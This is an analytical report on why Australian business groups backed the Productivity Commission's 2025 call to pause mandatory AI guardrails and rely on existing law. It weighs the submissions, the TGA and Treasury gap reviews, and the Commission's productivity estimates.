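# Business support for the Australian Productivity Commission's light-touch approach to AI regulation

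## The proposed AI guardrails and the Commission's call to pause them

In August 2025, Australia's Productivity Commission advised the federal government to pause its plan for binding rules on high-risk artificial intelligence (AI) and look first to existing laws. The country's main business associations supported the advice, as did companies such as Amazon, National Australia Bank and the retail group Wesfarmers. The approach is often called light-touch, though supporters tend to call it a middle ground. The government dropped the plan in December 2025, but eleven months later it announced binding standards for the companies that build the most capable AI models.

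The Commission is the government's independent advisory body on economic, social and environmental questions. It holds inquiries, takes public submissions and publishes recommendations, but it cannot make or enforce rules. On 13 December 2024, it received a request from the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, for five inquiries into reforms that would lift productivity growth, which in the decade to 2020 had been the slowest in 60 years. Commissioners Stephen King and Julie Abramson ran the inquiry into data and digital technology. The terms of reference asked for reforms that would raise output and living standards, and did not mention AI or its risks. The Commission considered the proposed guardrails with those economic aims in mind, whereas the government department that drew them up had mainly wanted to prevent harm.

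### The September 2024 proposal

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, then under the minister Ed Husic, published the proposals paper *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) on 5 September 2024. The department argued that Australian law was not fit for the distinct risks of AI, because much of it applies only after harm has occurred and much of it binds the business that uses an AI system but not the developer. It added that voluntary commitments had not been enough. Consultation closed on 4 October, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility*, a law firm's briefing by Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024).

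The department proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" for developers, who build or adapt AI models, and for deployers, who use AI to provide a product or service. In high-risk settings both would have to:

1. publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a plan for compliance;
2. run a risk management process;
3. secure their systems and check the quality and origin of their data;
4. test models before release and monitor systems afterwards;
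5. keep a human able to oversee the system and step in;
6. tell people when AI informs a decision about them, when they are dealing with AI and when AI made the content;
7. give the people a system affects a way to contest the result;
8. share information about data, models and systems along the supply chain;
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance;
10. complete a conformity assessment and certify that they comply.

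The first nine proposed guardrails matched a voluntary standard that the government issued at about the same time. The tenth item in the voluntary standard instead asked organisations to consult the people affected, and it required no certificate.

A system could count as high-risk because of its intended or foreseeable use. An organisation would assess how severe and widespread the harm would be to a person's human rights, health, safety or legal position, to groups and their cultural rights, and to the economy, society, environment and rule of law. A service that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would count as high-risk, but software that pre-fills payroll data from timesheets probably would not. The department leaned towards principles like these because a fixed list, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, can include trivial uses and miss new ones.

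The principles for identifying high-risk uses were vague. The Australian Information Industry Association, a technology trade body, complained in its submission that it was unclear whether a use became high-risk by breaching one principle or only by breaching several (AIIA, 2024). The complaint was reasonable, because the department had told organisations to consider the principles "as a whole", which does not settle the question.

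General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, would count as high-risk for a different reason. The department reasoned that nobody can list in advance everything such a model might do, and that by the time a harm becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it. It therefore proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models, though its consultation questions also raised the option of a threshold based on the computation used in training, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* opened with a request for clarity on these definitions.

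The department also left open how to turn the guardrails into law. Agencies could write them into the laws they already administered, sector by sector. Parliament could pass a framework act with common definitions that would take effect as other laws adopted them. Or it could pass an AI Act, with its own regulator, that would not apply where a sector's own law already met the standard. The department thought the sector-by-sector route was the least disruptive but likely to leave gaps, because it could impose duties before a product's release only where existing law already allowed them.

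### The interim report and its order of questions

King and Abramson made three draft recommendations on AI in the Productivity Commission's interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, released on 5 August 2025. First, the government should complete, publish and act on its gap analyses, which review whether existing law covers a harm that AI may cause, and should start them immediately where none had begun. Second, it should use AI-specific regulation, meaning rules that apply only because AI is involved, as a last resort. Third, it should pause all steps to mandate the guardrails until the gap analyses were complete. The Commission expected AI to add more than $116 billion to the economy over a decade and feared that poorly designed rules would reduce this gain.

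Although the Commission wanted to pause the guardrails, it accepted that they might one day apply to harms that nothing else could control. It wanted a set of questions to be asked in a fixed order, and the final version of *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), published that December, illustrates most of the steps.

A reviewer starts with a particular use of AI and asks whether it makes serious harm more likely than it would be without AI. Employers can discriminate against job applicants with or without software, so the reviewer considers only the risk the software adds. The reviewer then asks whether existing law covers that risk, perhaps with clearer guidance or firmer enforcement. If it is unclear whether the law applies, Parliament can amend it. For example, a Treasury review of the Australian Consumer Law found that the definition of "manufacturer" may need to change to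 clarify which obligations each business in the AI supply chain has.

If existing law cannot address a harm, the Commission's next choice is technology-neutral regulation, which targets the harm regardless of the tool that causes it. Its example is a 2024 change to the criminal code that made it an offence to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are photographs or AI deepfakes. Such rules do not become outdated as technology changes, and they leave no loophole for people who cause the same harm by other means.

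The reviewer considers an AI-specific rule only where a technology-neutral one is unworkable or too weak. Australia has technology-specific rules in other areas. For example, importers cannot bring in a car model that fails the Australian Design Rules, because the government judged that technology-neutral law would not deal adequately with vehicle defects. The Commission asked that any new law also bring a net benefit and, where possible, stay close to the rules of major economies.

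Reviewing existing law first puts the burden of proof on whoever wants an AI-specific rule, and it takes time. The Commission called the reviews urgent but set no deadline. Its final report listed three completed reviews, by the health department, the Treasury and the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. The Human Technology Institute, a university research centre, had urged the government to reform existing law, guided by a quick gap analysis, while work on the guardrails continued. The Commission answered that officials would then be designing the guardrails without knowing how they fitted with other regulation. That objection holds for the 2024 draft, but it is less convincing if officials take account of each review as it arrives.

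### Three objections to the guardrails

The Commission considered the guardrails reasonable as voluntary guidance, and especially useful to small firms without formal risk procedures. It objected to making them compulsory, giving two reasons in its interim report and three in its final report.

The Commission first objected that the guardrails would apply to every high-risk use of AI, regardless of whether existing law or a new technology-neutral law could address the risk. Its main example was medical devices. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) had found that the rules for these devices closely paralleled all ten guardrails, so a manufacturer already obeying the law would have to prove much the same thing twice, at extra cost and with no gain in safety.

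The department did consider existing law, however, so "ignored" is too strong. One of its three legal options was to write the guardrails into existing law, and it named medical devices as something an AI Act could exclude. The remaining objection is that the department had settled on ten duties before anyone knew where the law fell short.

The Commission's second concern was how broadly the guardrails would apply. If general-purpose models above some unspecified technical threshold were high-risk by default, the guardrails could cover everyday chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. If anything, the Commission understated its case, since the department said it preferred to cover all general-purpose models, with no threshold. Deployers would have duties as well as developers, so a shop that used one of these models for its help desk might also have come under the guardrails. The department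 would answer that a model with unforeseeable uses cannot be classified by use. That argument supports some duties on the developer, but it is a much weaker reason to impose the same ten duties on the shop.

In December, the Commission added the objection that the guardrails regulate processes (testing, record-keeping, risk management), not outcomes, and so do not directly prevent harm. A company could complete every step and still release a system that discriminates. The department had defended preventive duties by arguing that the alternative is to wait for harm and then for slow, expensive litigation. The Commission's own example, medical device law, also weakens its objection slightly. That law contains close parallels to the guardrails because it also imposes process requirements before a product reaches patients, and the Commission did not suggest repealing those requirements. Its case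 is therefore stronger against duplicated process rules than against process rules in general.

Some researchers went further and said existing laws could not work on AI without the guardrails, because the systems are too opaque for anyone to prove a breach. The Commission conceded that this might be true of some laws, but not all, and wanted gap analyses to find out which ones.

### What changed by the final report

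The government dropped the mandatory guardrails in favour of existing law in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. The Commission submitted its final report to the Treasurer eight days later and published it on 19 December. Because there were no longer any proposed guardrails to pause, the Commission removed its third draft recommendation, which had called for the pause, and welcomed the Plan.

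The Commission kept the last-resort test and specified that it applied to economy-wide laws, naming both the EU AI Act and the government's abandoned proposal. It also wanted an explicit commitment about what the government would do later, because the Plan had said what the government would rely on now.

The Commission also loosened its test for AI-specific rules somewhat. In August it would accept such a rule only if existing law could not adapt and technology-neutral regulation was "not feasible". By December it would also accept one where a neutral rule was feasible but could not adequately reduce the risk. Its account of foreign law changed too. In the interim report it called technology-specific regulation "still rare". In the final report it counted broad AI laws in jurisdictions with about 35% of the combined GDP of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and based its argument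 on the lack of consensus among them.

### The business bodies and the sequence of events

Business spoke mainly through five national associations. The Business Council of Australia represents the country's largest companies through their chief executives. The Tech Council of Australia represents technology companies, from start-ups to multinationals, and their investors. The Australian Information Industry Association is an older trade body for information technology suppliers. The Australian Industry Group is an employers' association that began in manufacturing and also has members in construction, transport and other industries. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry is a federation of state and territory chambers and industry associations, through which it represents many small firms.

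The main events ran as follows:

- 5 September 2024: the government proposes the mandatory guardrails.
- 13 December 2024: the Commission receives the Treasurer's request for an inquiry.
- 5 August 2025: the Commission recommends a pause in its interim report.
- 15 September 2025: submissions on the interim report fall due.
- 2 December 2025: the government drops the guardrails in the National AI Plan.
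- 19 December 2025: the Commission publishes its final report.
- 10 November 2026: the government announces legislated standards for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

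## Which business groups backed the pause, and their case for relying on existing law

The Productivity Commission received more than 700 submissions after its interim report. Its final report listed ten business and industry submissions that favoured delaying mandatory guardrails until the gap analyses were complete. They came from three of the five national associations, three large companies and four smaller bodies.

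| Position, according to the Commission | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Delay mandatory rules until gap analyses are complete | Amazon; Australian Higher Education Industrial Association; Australian Information Industry Association; Business Council of Australia; Institute of Public Accountants; Medical Software Industry Association; Minerals Council of Australia; National Australia Bank (NAB); Tech Council of Australia; Wesfarmers |
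| Disagree with delay | Alannah & Madeline Foundation; Australian Council of Trade Unions; Centre of Excellence for the Digital Child; Digital Rights Watch; Electronic Frontiers Australia; Global Shield Australia; Good Ancestors; Governance Institute of Australia; International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children Australia; Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance; SRI4GoodAI; Terri Janke and Company; United Workers Union; UNSW AI Institute |
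| Support gap analyses, with reservations about the pause | Australian Research Data Commons; Free TV Australia; Law Council of Australia |

The Commission's list of supporters and opponents of the pause is incomplete. It omits the Insurance Council of Australia, which supported all three draft recommendations on AI, including the pause, in its submission on behalf of general insurers, *Interim Report on Harnessing Data and Digital Technology* (2025). It also omits the Australian Academy of Science, which opposed the pause in its *Submission—Productivity Commission’s Five pillars of productivity inquiries* (2025). The Australian Industry Group backed the Commission in public, although its only formal contribution was a questionnaire response. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry made two submissions, but the Commission did not place it in any of the three groups.

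Several of the ten groups represent organisations that mainly use AI rather than build it. Mining companies use it to run autonomous trucks, trains and drills, universities use it in teaching, and businesses including NAB use it in customer service. These organisations had their own reasons to object if their uses were classed as high-risk.

The Productivity Commission did not quote the Tech Council's reasons for favouring delay. During an earlier government consultation, Kate Pounder, then the council's chief executive, said in iTnews' *What gaps need to be addressed for AI regulation* that Australia was not "starting from scratch" because it had privacy, copyright and consumer law. She said gaps would appear where technology created uses those laws were not written for. In July, before the interim report, Muscat (2025) reported in *AI policy in focus as the federal government looks to boost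 productivity* that Amazon welcomed the Commission's review of the regulatory framework.

Some groups that supported the pause did not rule out AI-specific rules. The Insurance Council of Australia would accept them once a gap analysis had found specific harms that nothing else could control, and it also wanted a cost-benefit analysis. The Australian Information Industry Association told the Commission that, until AI's development was clearer, any new laws should cover only high-risk uses. But because the reviews had no deadline, a business that opposed the guardrails outright could also have supported the pause.

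### The argument that the law already applies

Bran Black, chief executive of the Business Council of Australia, called the Commission's approach a "sensible middle ground" in August 2025. In the council's *Productivity Commission provides the right middle ground on AI regulation*, he said that existing laws would let Australia benefit from AI while still protecting people, and that nearly 30 industry groups agreed.

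Innes Willox, chief executive of the Australian Industry Group, wanted government to regulate behaviour, "not technology", according to Accounting Times' *‘Tech bros get all the benefits’* (2025). He said various laws already regulate misinformation, discrimination and unfair practices, which are often cited as risks of AI. For example, a business may not misrepresent its products, whether by fax or with AI.

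This is a good argument, though a limited one. A customer misled by a chatbot should not have fewer rights than one misled by a salesperson, and there is no obvious reason to give her more. Courts and regulators also have long experience of deciding what counts as misleading. They would have to build up a new body of decisions under an AI law.

Some evidence for this view comes from critics of the pause. In *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, written on behalf of the Human Technology Institute, Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) cite Robodebt, the federal government's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, as an example of what badly governed automation can cost. The government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, but the scheme led to $2.4 billion in payouts to the people affected. They acknowledge that Robodebt was not an AI system, because it relied on a fairly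 crude algorithm. A law that applied only to AI would probably have missed it, whereas a law on automated decisions of any kind could have covered it. However, existing law did not prevent Robodebt either, and the payouts came only after the harm.

Banks and insurers argued more narrowly that their own industries already have many rules. The Productivity Commission agreed with a 2024 statement by Westpac that financial services face "extensive regulatory requirements, many of which will apply where AI is used". The Insurance Council of Australia said that existing law was mitigating most AI risks, and that four pieces of legislation govern how insurers handle personal information. It also warned that new regulation can raise the price of insurance, including cyber, professional indemnity and directors' cover, but gave no estimate.

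The claim is plausible, but nobody had tested it in public. None of the three completed reviews the Commission listed covered banking or insurance law. The Reserve Bank and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, were monitoring AI but had not announced public reviews. The four pieces of legislation the insurers cited concern the handling of data, not whether an AI system has priced a policy or refused a claim fairly. Other insurance law may well cover that, but the council did not examine whether it does.

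Organisations that support relying on "existing law" can have quite different laws in mind. The Insurance Council of Australia wanted the government to rely on existing law for AI, but also to reassess the outstanding proposals for reforming the Privacy Act, one of the laws that would have to cover AI. It did not oppose privacy regulation, but favoured a general duty of care over detailed rules. Davis and colleagues, by contrast, wanted the outstanding privacy reforms implemented urgently.

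Employers and unions had a similar disagreement about workplace law. Enterprise agreements must require employers to consult staff about major changes likely to affect them significantly, and industry awards contain similar clauses. The Business Council and the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry thought these provisions were adequate for AI, while the Australian Council of Trade Unions and the United Workers Union did not.

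### What the medicines and consumer law reviews found

The TGA and the Treasury had done the kind of review the Commission wanted, so their findings offer some test of the argument.

The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) reviewed its legislation and found it "largely appropriate" for the increasing use of AI in therapeutic goods. As part of the review, it consulted the public and compared its work with the proposed guardrails. The Productivity Commission considered the review particularly rigorous and offered it as a template for other agencies.

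The TGA, a specialist regulator, looked for gaps in its framework and found that most of it could stay. This supports the businesses' case, especially that of the medical software companies. However, medical devices are an unusual test, because their rules already resembled the guardrails. The finding provides little evidence about software that ranks job applicants, which faces no comparable check before an employer buys it. The TGA was also reviewing its own legislation, which it may be inclined to favour.

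The word "largely" also matters because the TGA found that the definitions of "manufacturer" and "sponsor" (broadly, the business responsible for supplying a product in Australia) might need amendment. Many of its findings needed further review, and it planned more consultation during 2025 and 2026. The review also focused on one piece of legislation and left broader AI policy aside. Even the review the Commission used as a model was therefore a first stage that left some of the harder questions unresolved.

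The Treasury's review is a better test of the general argument, because the Australian Consumer Law applies across most of the economy. The review found that "manufacturer" may need a clearer definition, which can matter a great deal when several businesses contribute to a product. For example, one company might train a model, a second adapt it, a third build it into a household device and a shop sell the device. If the device injures someone because of a model error, the customer needs to know which of these businesses has the manufacturer's obligations.

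A supporter of the pause could reasonably argue that Parliament should amend only the definition. Customers would keep their existing rights, the same regulator and courts would enforce them, and the change would be much less disruptive than a new AI Act. A critic could answer that the Treasury had found an example of the problem the department complained of in 2024, that laws fail to cover the developer. Until Parliament acts, neither the customer nor the four businesses can be sure of their legal position.

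The TGA and the Treasury had trouble with the same word, which gives some support to Davis and colleagues' proposal for a framework law. It would set default definitions for the whole economy, and other laws could depart from them where there was good reason. Without it, each agency may decide for itself who "makes" an AI system. Some variation would be sensible, since the maker of a medical device may need different duties from the maker of a toaster, but it would be odd for every agency to write its definitions from scratch.

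### What large firms already do

The Productivity Commission also supported the businesses' case by pointing out that larger organisations already follow approaches similar to the guardrails. It cited submissions from sixteen organisations, including the Commonwealth Bank, Telstra, Microsoft, IBM, Mastercard and two universities. None of the sixteen is among the ten it named as favouring delay, although some may belong to the associations.

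If these organisations already test their systems and manage the risks, a legal mandate would do little to make those systems safer. It would also add little to their costs, so a company that calls the mandate redundant has a weaker case that the guardrails would be a heavy burden on big business.

Voluntarily following a "similar" approach costs a firm less than proving to an outsider that it has complied with the law. The mandatory version would have added a conformity assessment and certificate, and made a lapse a breach of the law. A large firm might reasonably object to that extra cost, particularly if its industry regulator already asks for much of the same evidence. But this is an objection to certification and duplication, and it doesn't apply to most of the ten duties.

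The evidence is also limited because organisations were describing their own practices to the government, and those with good practices had more reason to do so. Size and resources do not guarantee good practice. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of the Australian Taxation Office, which had 43 AI models in production in 2025 and had not completed a data ethics assessment for 74% of them. The tax office is not a company, but it is a large organisation with strong reasons to be careful. A mandate would matter most for organisations like this and for small firms with no formal risk procedures, but the sixteen submissions contain no evidence about either.

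### What the researchers disputed

Like the business groups, Davis, Sacher and Santow wanted a "middle course", a phrase they took from the Treasurer, and would make technology-neutral legislation the default. They also wanted a cost-benefit analysis, though one that covered the costs of AI's harms and who would receive the gains.

Davis and colleagues disagreed with the Productivity Commission mainly about the scale of the reviews, and so about whether the guardrails should wait for them. The Commission expected gap analyses to cover most areas of civil and criminal law. Davis and colleagues thought reviewing the whole body of law was unnecessary and too big a task, and would have reviewed only the areas where AI poses the greatest risk. Only three reviews were complete by December 2025, so their concern about delay was fair.

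The Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, a research centre, argued that AI is too opaque for existing law. *Submission to Productivity Commission Pillar 3*, by Sheard, Suzor and colleagues, called for an overarching AI law to make other laws usable and cited complex supply chains as a further obstacle.

Existing law may be hard to enforce in cases like the CV-scanning service that the department gave as an example of high-risk AI. Discrimination law already forbids an employer to reject an applicant because of her race. But she may not know that software rejected her, and even the employer may not know why it gave her a low score. The proposed guardrails on disclosure, contesting results and record-keeping might have given her some of the evidence she needed. Willox's snake oil seller is an easier case, because customers can see the claim and compare it with the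 product.

The Productivity Commission accepted that AI could complicate liability. It said reviewers may need to examine whether the developer, deployer or user should be responsible, whether the law might treat a model as someone's "agent", and whether opacity makes it harder to prove what caused a harm. But it considered the guardrails too rigid because they would be unnecessary in some high-risk uses and insufficient in others. This is a good response to the claim that every existing law needs the guardrails, but it is less helpful to a job applicant who would have to wait for a review of discrimination law. A general duty to explain automated decisions might serve her as well as an AI-specific rule, though it would also require legislation.

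For some harms, the law is clear and the difficulty is enforcement. Davis and colleagues note that scams cost Australians more than $2 billion in 2024. They cite a report attributing a rise of over 25% in losses in early 2025 to AI, and suggest that AI could be adding around $500 million a year. That estimate is rough, but even if it is right, fraud is already illegal, and scammers are unlikely to comply with new requirements such as conformity assessments. The Commission's preference for better enforcement or higher penalties seems sensible here, at least as a first response. Whether to impose duties on the developers whose models scammers use is a separate question.

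The Gradient Institute, a non-profit that researches AI safety and ethics, questioned whether the Commission's method suited the most capable general-purpose models. In *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025), the institute argued that the draft recommendations would hardly change if "AI" were replaced with a well-understood new form of transport. It took this as a sign that the Commission had treated AI as a conventional technology.

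The institute argued that this was a mistake because the capabilities of advanced models can change faster than agencies can complete their reviews. It added that people use these models in many unanticipated ways, so an agency that reviews one use at a time may miss others. It also doubted that a regulator could assess the risks reliably, because even developers understand little about how their models work internally.

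These points count against relying on existing law for general-purpose models, but much less so when a mining company uses AI to predict when a drill needs maintenance. The Gradient Institute itself did not call for broad mandatory rules straight away. Its priority was a national body to research AI and monitor its capabilities and risks. The government's new AI Safety Institute would test and monitor emerging systems, and the Productivity Commission later welcomed the help it could give regulators. That help would improve the reviews, but it doesn't settle what to do if a dangerous capability appears before a review is finished.

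### Divisions among business and professional bodies

Support for the pause was strongest among bodies that represent companies, while those that represent professionals were more divided. The Australian Computer Society, which represents people who work in technology, welcomed the interim report's attention to digital skills but urged "action, not pause" on regulation (ACS, 2025). The Governance Institute of Australia, whose members advise organisations on governance and risk, also disagreed with a pause, but the Institute of Public Accountants favoured one.

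CPA Australia, another accounting body, supported a cautious approach to regulation but wanted more from the Commission. In *Cautious approach to AI regulation welcome* (2025), it warned the government not to assume that small and medium-sized businesses were ready to adopt AI, and said the Commission had missed an opportunity to recommend investment in helping them. It asked for better incentives and education programmes, according to CommsRoom's *SMEs risk falling behind without support for AI adoption says CPA Australia*. In CPA Australia's survey, only 18% of Australian small businesses had sought advice from IT consultants or specialists in the previous year, compared with a survey average of 28%.

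That figure poses a problem for both sides of the debate. Ten new duties would be hard on a small firm with no specialist to consult. But the same firm may not know how privacy, consumer and discrimination law apply to the AI tool it has just bought, and a pause does not help it find out. The Internet Association of Australia, which mostly represents small and medium-sized internet providers, complained more generally that regulation places a disproportionate burden on smaller businesses, without singling out the guardrails (IAA 2025).

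The Business Software Alliance, a global trade body for software companies, praised the Commission's focus on emerging technologies but asked it to prioritise high-risk uses and establish clear roles in the AI supply chain (BSA 2025). The second request concerns a problem similar to the one the Treasury had found in consumer law. It suggests that at least some businesses wanted the government to decide who was responsible for what, rather than simply leave the law as it was.

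The Digital Industry Group (DIGI), which represents online platforms, wanted the government to give regulators the resources to assess how far existing law covers AI in each sector. The Australian Research Data Commons and Davis and colleagues also wanted better-resourced regulators but were less comfortable with the pause. The Productivity Commission noted that the 2024–25 Budget provided just under $40 million over five years for policies and capability to support safe and responsible AI. That money had to cover more than the legal reviews, and the Commission was now asking for reviews across most of Australian law.

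## The argument from investment and competitiveness

Business supporters of the pause also said that binding rules would make Australia poorer. They argued that AI raises productivity, but that strict rules, or the prospect of them, discourage companies from building and buying it. Capital and skilled people would then go to countries with easier rules, and Australia would fall behind. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. For example, AI could make Australia much richer even if imposing ten duties on high-risk uses made little difference to how many firms adopted it.

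### The Business Council's agenda and Farquhar's data-centre hub

The Business Council of Australia's *Accelerating Australia's AI Agenda* (June 2025) proposed sixteen actions to make the country a recognised leader in AI by 2028. The council warned that "overly burdensome, ambiguous, or premature regulations" would deter investment and put Australian businesses at a disadvantage.

The council's main evidence came from the European Union. It cited Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which found that regulation had held back AI adoption. The council also said the EU AI Act added months to product launches, but its examples are weak. It said Meta's Llama 4 models were delayed by 18 months in the EU, but Meta released them in April 2025, two months before the council's report, so nobody could have observed an 18-month delay. It attributed the late arrival of Apple's AI features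 to the Digital Markets Act, which is a competition law. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were not due to apply until August 2026.

The council was more open to legislation than these warnings suggest. It would accept a framework law if a review of existing law found clear gaps, as long as the new law gave existing regulators shared definitions and covered only high-risk uses. It objected to the EU's approach of also regulating general-purpose models. The council thought clear, trusted regulation would attract investment, and it wanted the government to have risk-based rules in place by June 2026.

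Scott Farquhar, co-founder of the software company Atlassian and chair of the Tech Council, spoke at the National Press Club on 30 July 2025, six days before the Commission's interim report. In *Tech Council boss Scott Farquhar on Australia's AI future and techno optimism* (Farquhar, 2025), an edited text of the speech, he proposed that Australia host data centres for all of Southeast Asia. He said Australia had the land, engineers, legal system and affordable green power, whereas Singapore had paused new data centres because it was running out of land and power. He compared the opportunity to Singapore's early investment in container shipping in the 1970s.

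Farquhar named three barriers to the hub: copyright law, a shortage of tradespeople, and other countries' wish to keep their data under their own laws. He suggested qualifications that take six to twelve months, to train workers faster, and "digital embassies" to reassure foreign governments. These would be secure data centres on Australian soil that operate under the client country's law.

The guardrails were not among these barriers. Later in the speech, Farquhar said that current regulations were broadly fit for AI but that uncertainty about future legislation was "already deterring international investment". He did not name an investor or give an amount.

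The guardrails would have affected the hub at most indirectly, since a company that rents out computing capacity is not obviously a developer or deployer of AI. The Business Council of Australia blamed slow and complex planning approvals for delays to data centres, and said that approval within two months was becoming global best practice. Even so, it cited a projection that Australia's data-centre capacity would grow from 1,350 megawatts in 2024 to 3,100 in 2030.

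### How much AI might add to the economy

Economists disagree about how much AI will raise multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour or capital does not explain. The Productivity Commission found estimates from 0.5% to 13% over a decade and considered a gain above 2.3% likely. It reached the 2.3% figure by revising the lowest estimate, which the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated by multiplying the share of the economy that AI would affect by the productivity gain in that share.

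| Step in the calculation | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of tasks AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 70% |
| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain where firms use AI | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Multifactor productivity gain over a decade | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The largest change is to the share of tasks for which AI would be profitable. Acemoglu's 23% came from a study of computer vision that used 2022 computing prices and assumed each firm would build its own system. The Commission assumed that half of AI use would involve custom systems, profitable for 50% of tasks, and half would involve ready-made products, profitable for 90%, for an average of 70%. This change alone raises the estimate from 0.53% to about 1.6%.

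The Commission also assumed that half of AI uses would save capital as well as labour. If a programmer produces more with AI, for example, the firm also gets more from her laptop and office space.

Both revisions are reasonable assumptions. A chatbot subscription cost about $40 a month, while a 1% rise in the average worker's productivity was worth about $150. Most of the evidence on individual tasks also came from older, less capable models. The 13% estimate is more speculative because it comes from a comparison with past technological revolutions.

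The Commission converted the 2.3% gain into a labour productivity gain of about 4.3% by dividing it by 0.53, labour's share of national income. The labour productivity gain is larger because firms usually respond to higher productivity by investing in more equipment, which raises output again. A 4.3% gain on Australia's 2023–24 GDP of $2.67 trillion is worth about $116 billion, or $4,400 per person. The same calculation for a 0.5% gain gives roughly $25 billion, close to the Commission's published figure of $26 billion.

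The Commission described the $116 billion as extra GDP "over the next decade", but the calculation uses a single year's GDP. The figure is therefore an estimate of how much higher annual output would be once the full gain had arrived, not a ten-year total.

Neither figure measures the cost of the guardrails. The Commission said it could not directly estimate the effect of its proposed AI reforms, so it offered AI's total contribution as a benchmark. Under its formula, if compliance costs reduced the share of profitable tasks from 70% to 63%, annual output would be about $12 billion lower. If the guardrails increased trust and helped raise that share to 77%, output would be higher by the same amount. These are illustrations, and the Commission had no evidence for either change.

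Farquhar used a similar number, $115 billion a year by 2030, which came from a 2023 report by Microsoft and the Tech Council. According to the Business Council of Australia, that report estimated that generative AI would add between $45 billion and $115 billion a year, depending on how quickly businesses adopted it. The top figure is close to the Commission's $116 billion by coincidence, since the two estimates cover different technologies and periods. The $70 billion gap between the report's low and high estimates doesn't measure the cost of regulation, because firms may also adopt AI slowly for lack of skills or money.

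### What privacy law can predict

The Productivity Commission's evidence that regulation can reduce investment mostly concerned the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in 2018. The Commission cited Jia and colleagues, who found that technology venture investment in Europe fell by 24% relative to the United States. Demirer and colleagues found that European firms reduced their data storage by 26%, also relative to the United States. Janssen and colleagues found that the law halved the number of new apps entering the global market.

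Comparing Europe with the United States helps separate the GDPR's effect from worldwide changes in technology and finance. The comparison assumes that both would have followed similar trends without the law. The Commission noted that the law also affected many American firms, which could make the estimates too low. The estimates could also be too high if investors moved money from Europe to the United States, because the gap would then widen by more than Europe lost. Most of the studies were short-term, and firms may since have adapted.

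These numbers are harder to apply to AI guardrails. The fall in data storage may partly show that the GDPR was working, because the law bars organisations from collecting more personal data than they need. The guardrails were not meant to reduce the use of AI. The GDPR also covers almost any organisation that handles personal data, whereas most uses of AI would not have counted as high-risk. However, the department's preference for including every general-purpose model would have brought many more businesses under the guardrails. The studies also measured economic costs without weighing them against the value of better privacy.

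The GDPR findings on compliance costs are more relevant. In one survey of firms active in privacy, those with at least 5,000 employees spent an average of more than US$3 million on the transition to the GDPR, and smaller firms had proportionally higher costs. Testing, record-keeping and certification under the guardrails could also have cost smaller firms proportionally more, since a start-up would have to do much of the same paperwork as a large company. The GDPR research is therefore a good reason to worry about small firms, but not to expect a 24% fall in Australian AI investment.

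Australia's small market makes the business argument somewhat stronger. A developer may accept costly rules to reach customers across the EU, but delay or withhold a product in a market of 27 million people. This is mainly an argument against unusual rules, because a company that already complies with EU law could meet similar Australian duties more cheaply. If the duties apply to any model offered to Australians, a developer that moves its staff and computers overseas must still comply unless it gives up its Australian customers.

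### Whether a pause reduces uncertainty

The prospect of a law can deter investment before anyone knows what the law will require. For example, a lender might postpone an AI system for assessing loans if new rules could force it to redesign the system a year later.

The Australian Information Industry Association told the Productivity Commission that unfinished legislation had created a "wait-and-see" effect and dampened investment. MYOB, an accounting software company, wanted to know the status of the guardrails, their likely timetable, who in the supply chain would bear the legal risk and what would count as high-risk. Montu, a medicinal cannabis company, also told the Commission that unclear guidelines and liability had made businesses hesitant to adopt AI.

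These statements are plausible, but the Commission reported no cancelled projects or amounts of lost investment. The companies did not all want the same remedy. The Australian Information Industry Association preferred to rely on existing law, while a finished set of guardrails might have answered MYOB's questions. Montu was mainly worried about regulatory overreach, but also said that a lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own".

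The Commission argued that a new AI law would increase uncertainty, because courts might need to interpret it and it could overlap with other laws. That is likely in the first few years. But courts may also need to interpret amendments to existing laws, and any of the reviews the Commission proposed could lead to such amendments.

A pause makes costly rules less likely in the near future, but businesses have to wait longer to learn the eventual rules. It would have answered only one of MYOB's four questions, the one about the status of the guardrails, and only temporarily. The Business Council of Australia warned in June 2025 that business investment would "stagnate" until the regulatory question was settled. Its support for a pause two months later was consistent with that warning only if the reviews were quick. In December the government dropped the guardrails, which gave businesses a clearer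 answer, but it announced new legislated standards eleven months later.

Weak regulation could also slow adoption if people do not trust AI. The council cited a 2023 survey in which 69% of Australians said AI products made them nervous, compared with a global average of 52%. It called public trust the "bedrock" of successful adoption. The Commission agreed that consistent regulation could make businesses more willing to invest. Neither body tested whether the guardrails would have increased trust enough to outweigh their costs.

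### Whether Australia is falling behind

In the first quarter of 2025, 82% of Australian firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI, compared with 33% of those with four or fewer, according to government figures cited by the Productivity Commission. The guardrails were not in force for either group. Large firms had adopted AI more widely even though they probably had more reason to worry about the guardrails, since they are more likely to build their own systems.

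The Business Council of Australia also reported that nearly a quarter of small and medium-sized businesses struggled to find the expertise to implement AI, and more than 40% had not yet considered adopting it. The council's proposals for grants and technical advice would address these problems more directly than a pause.

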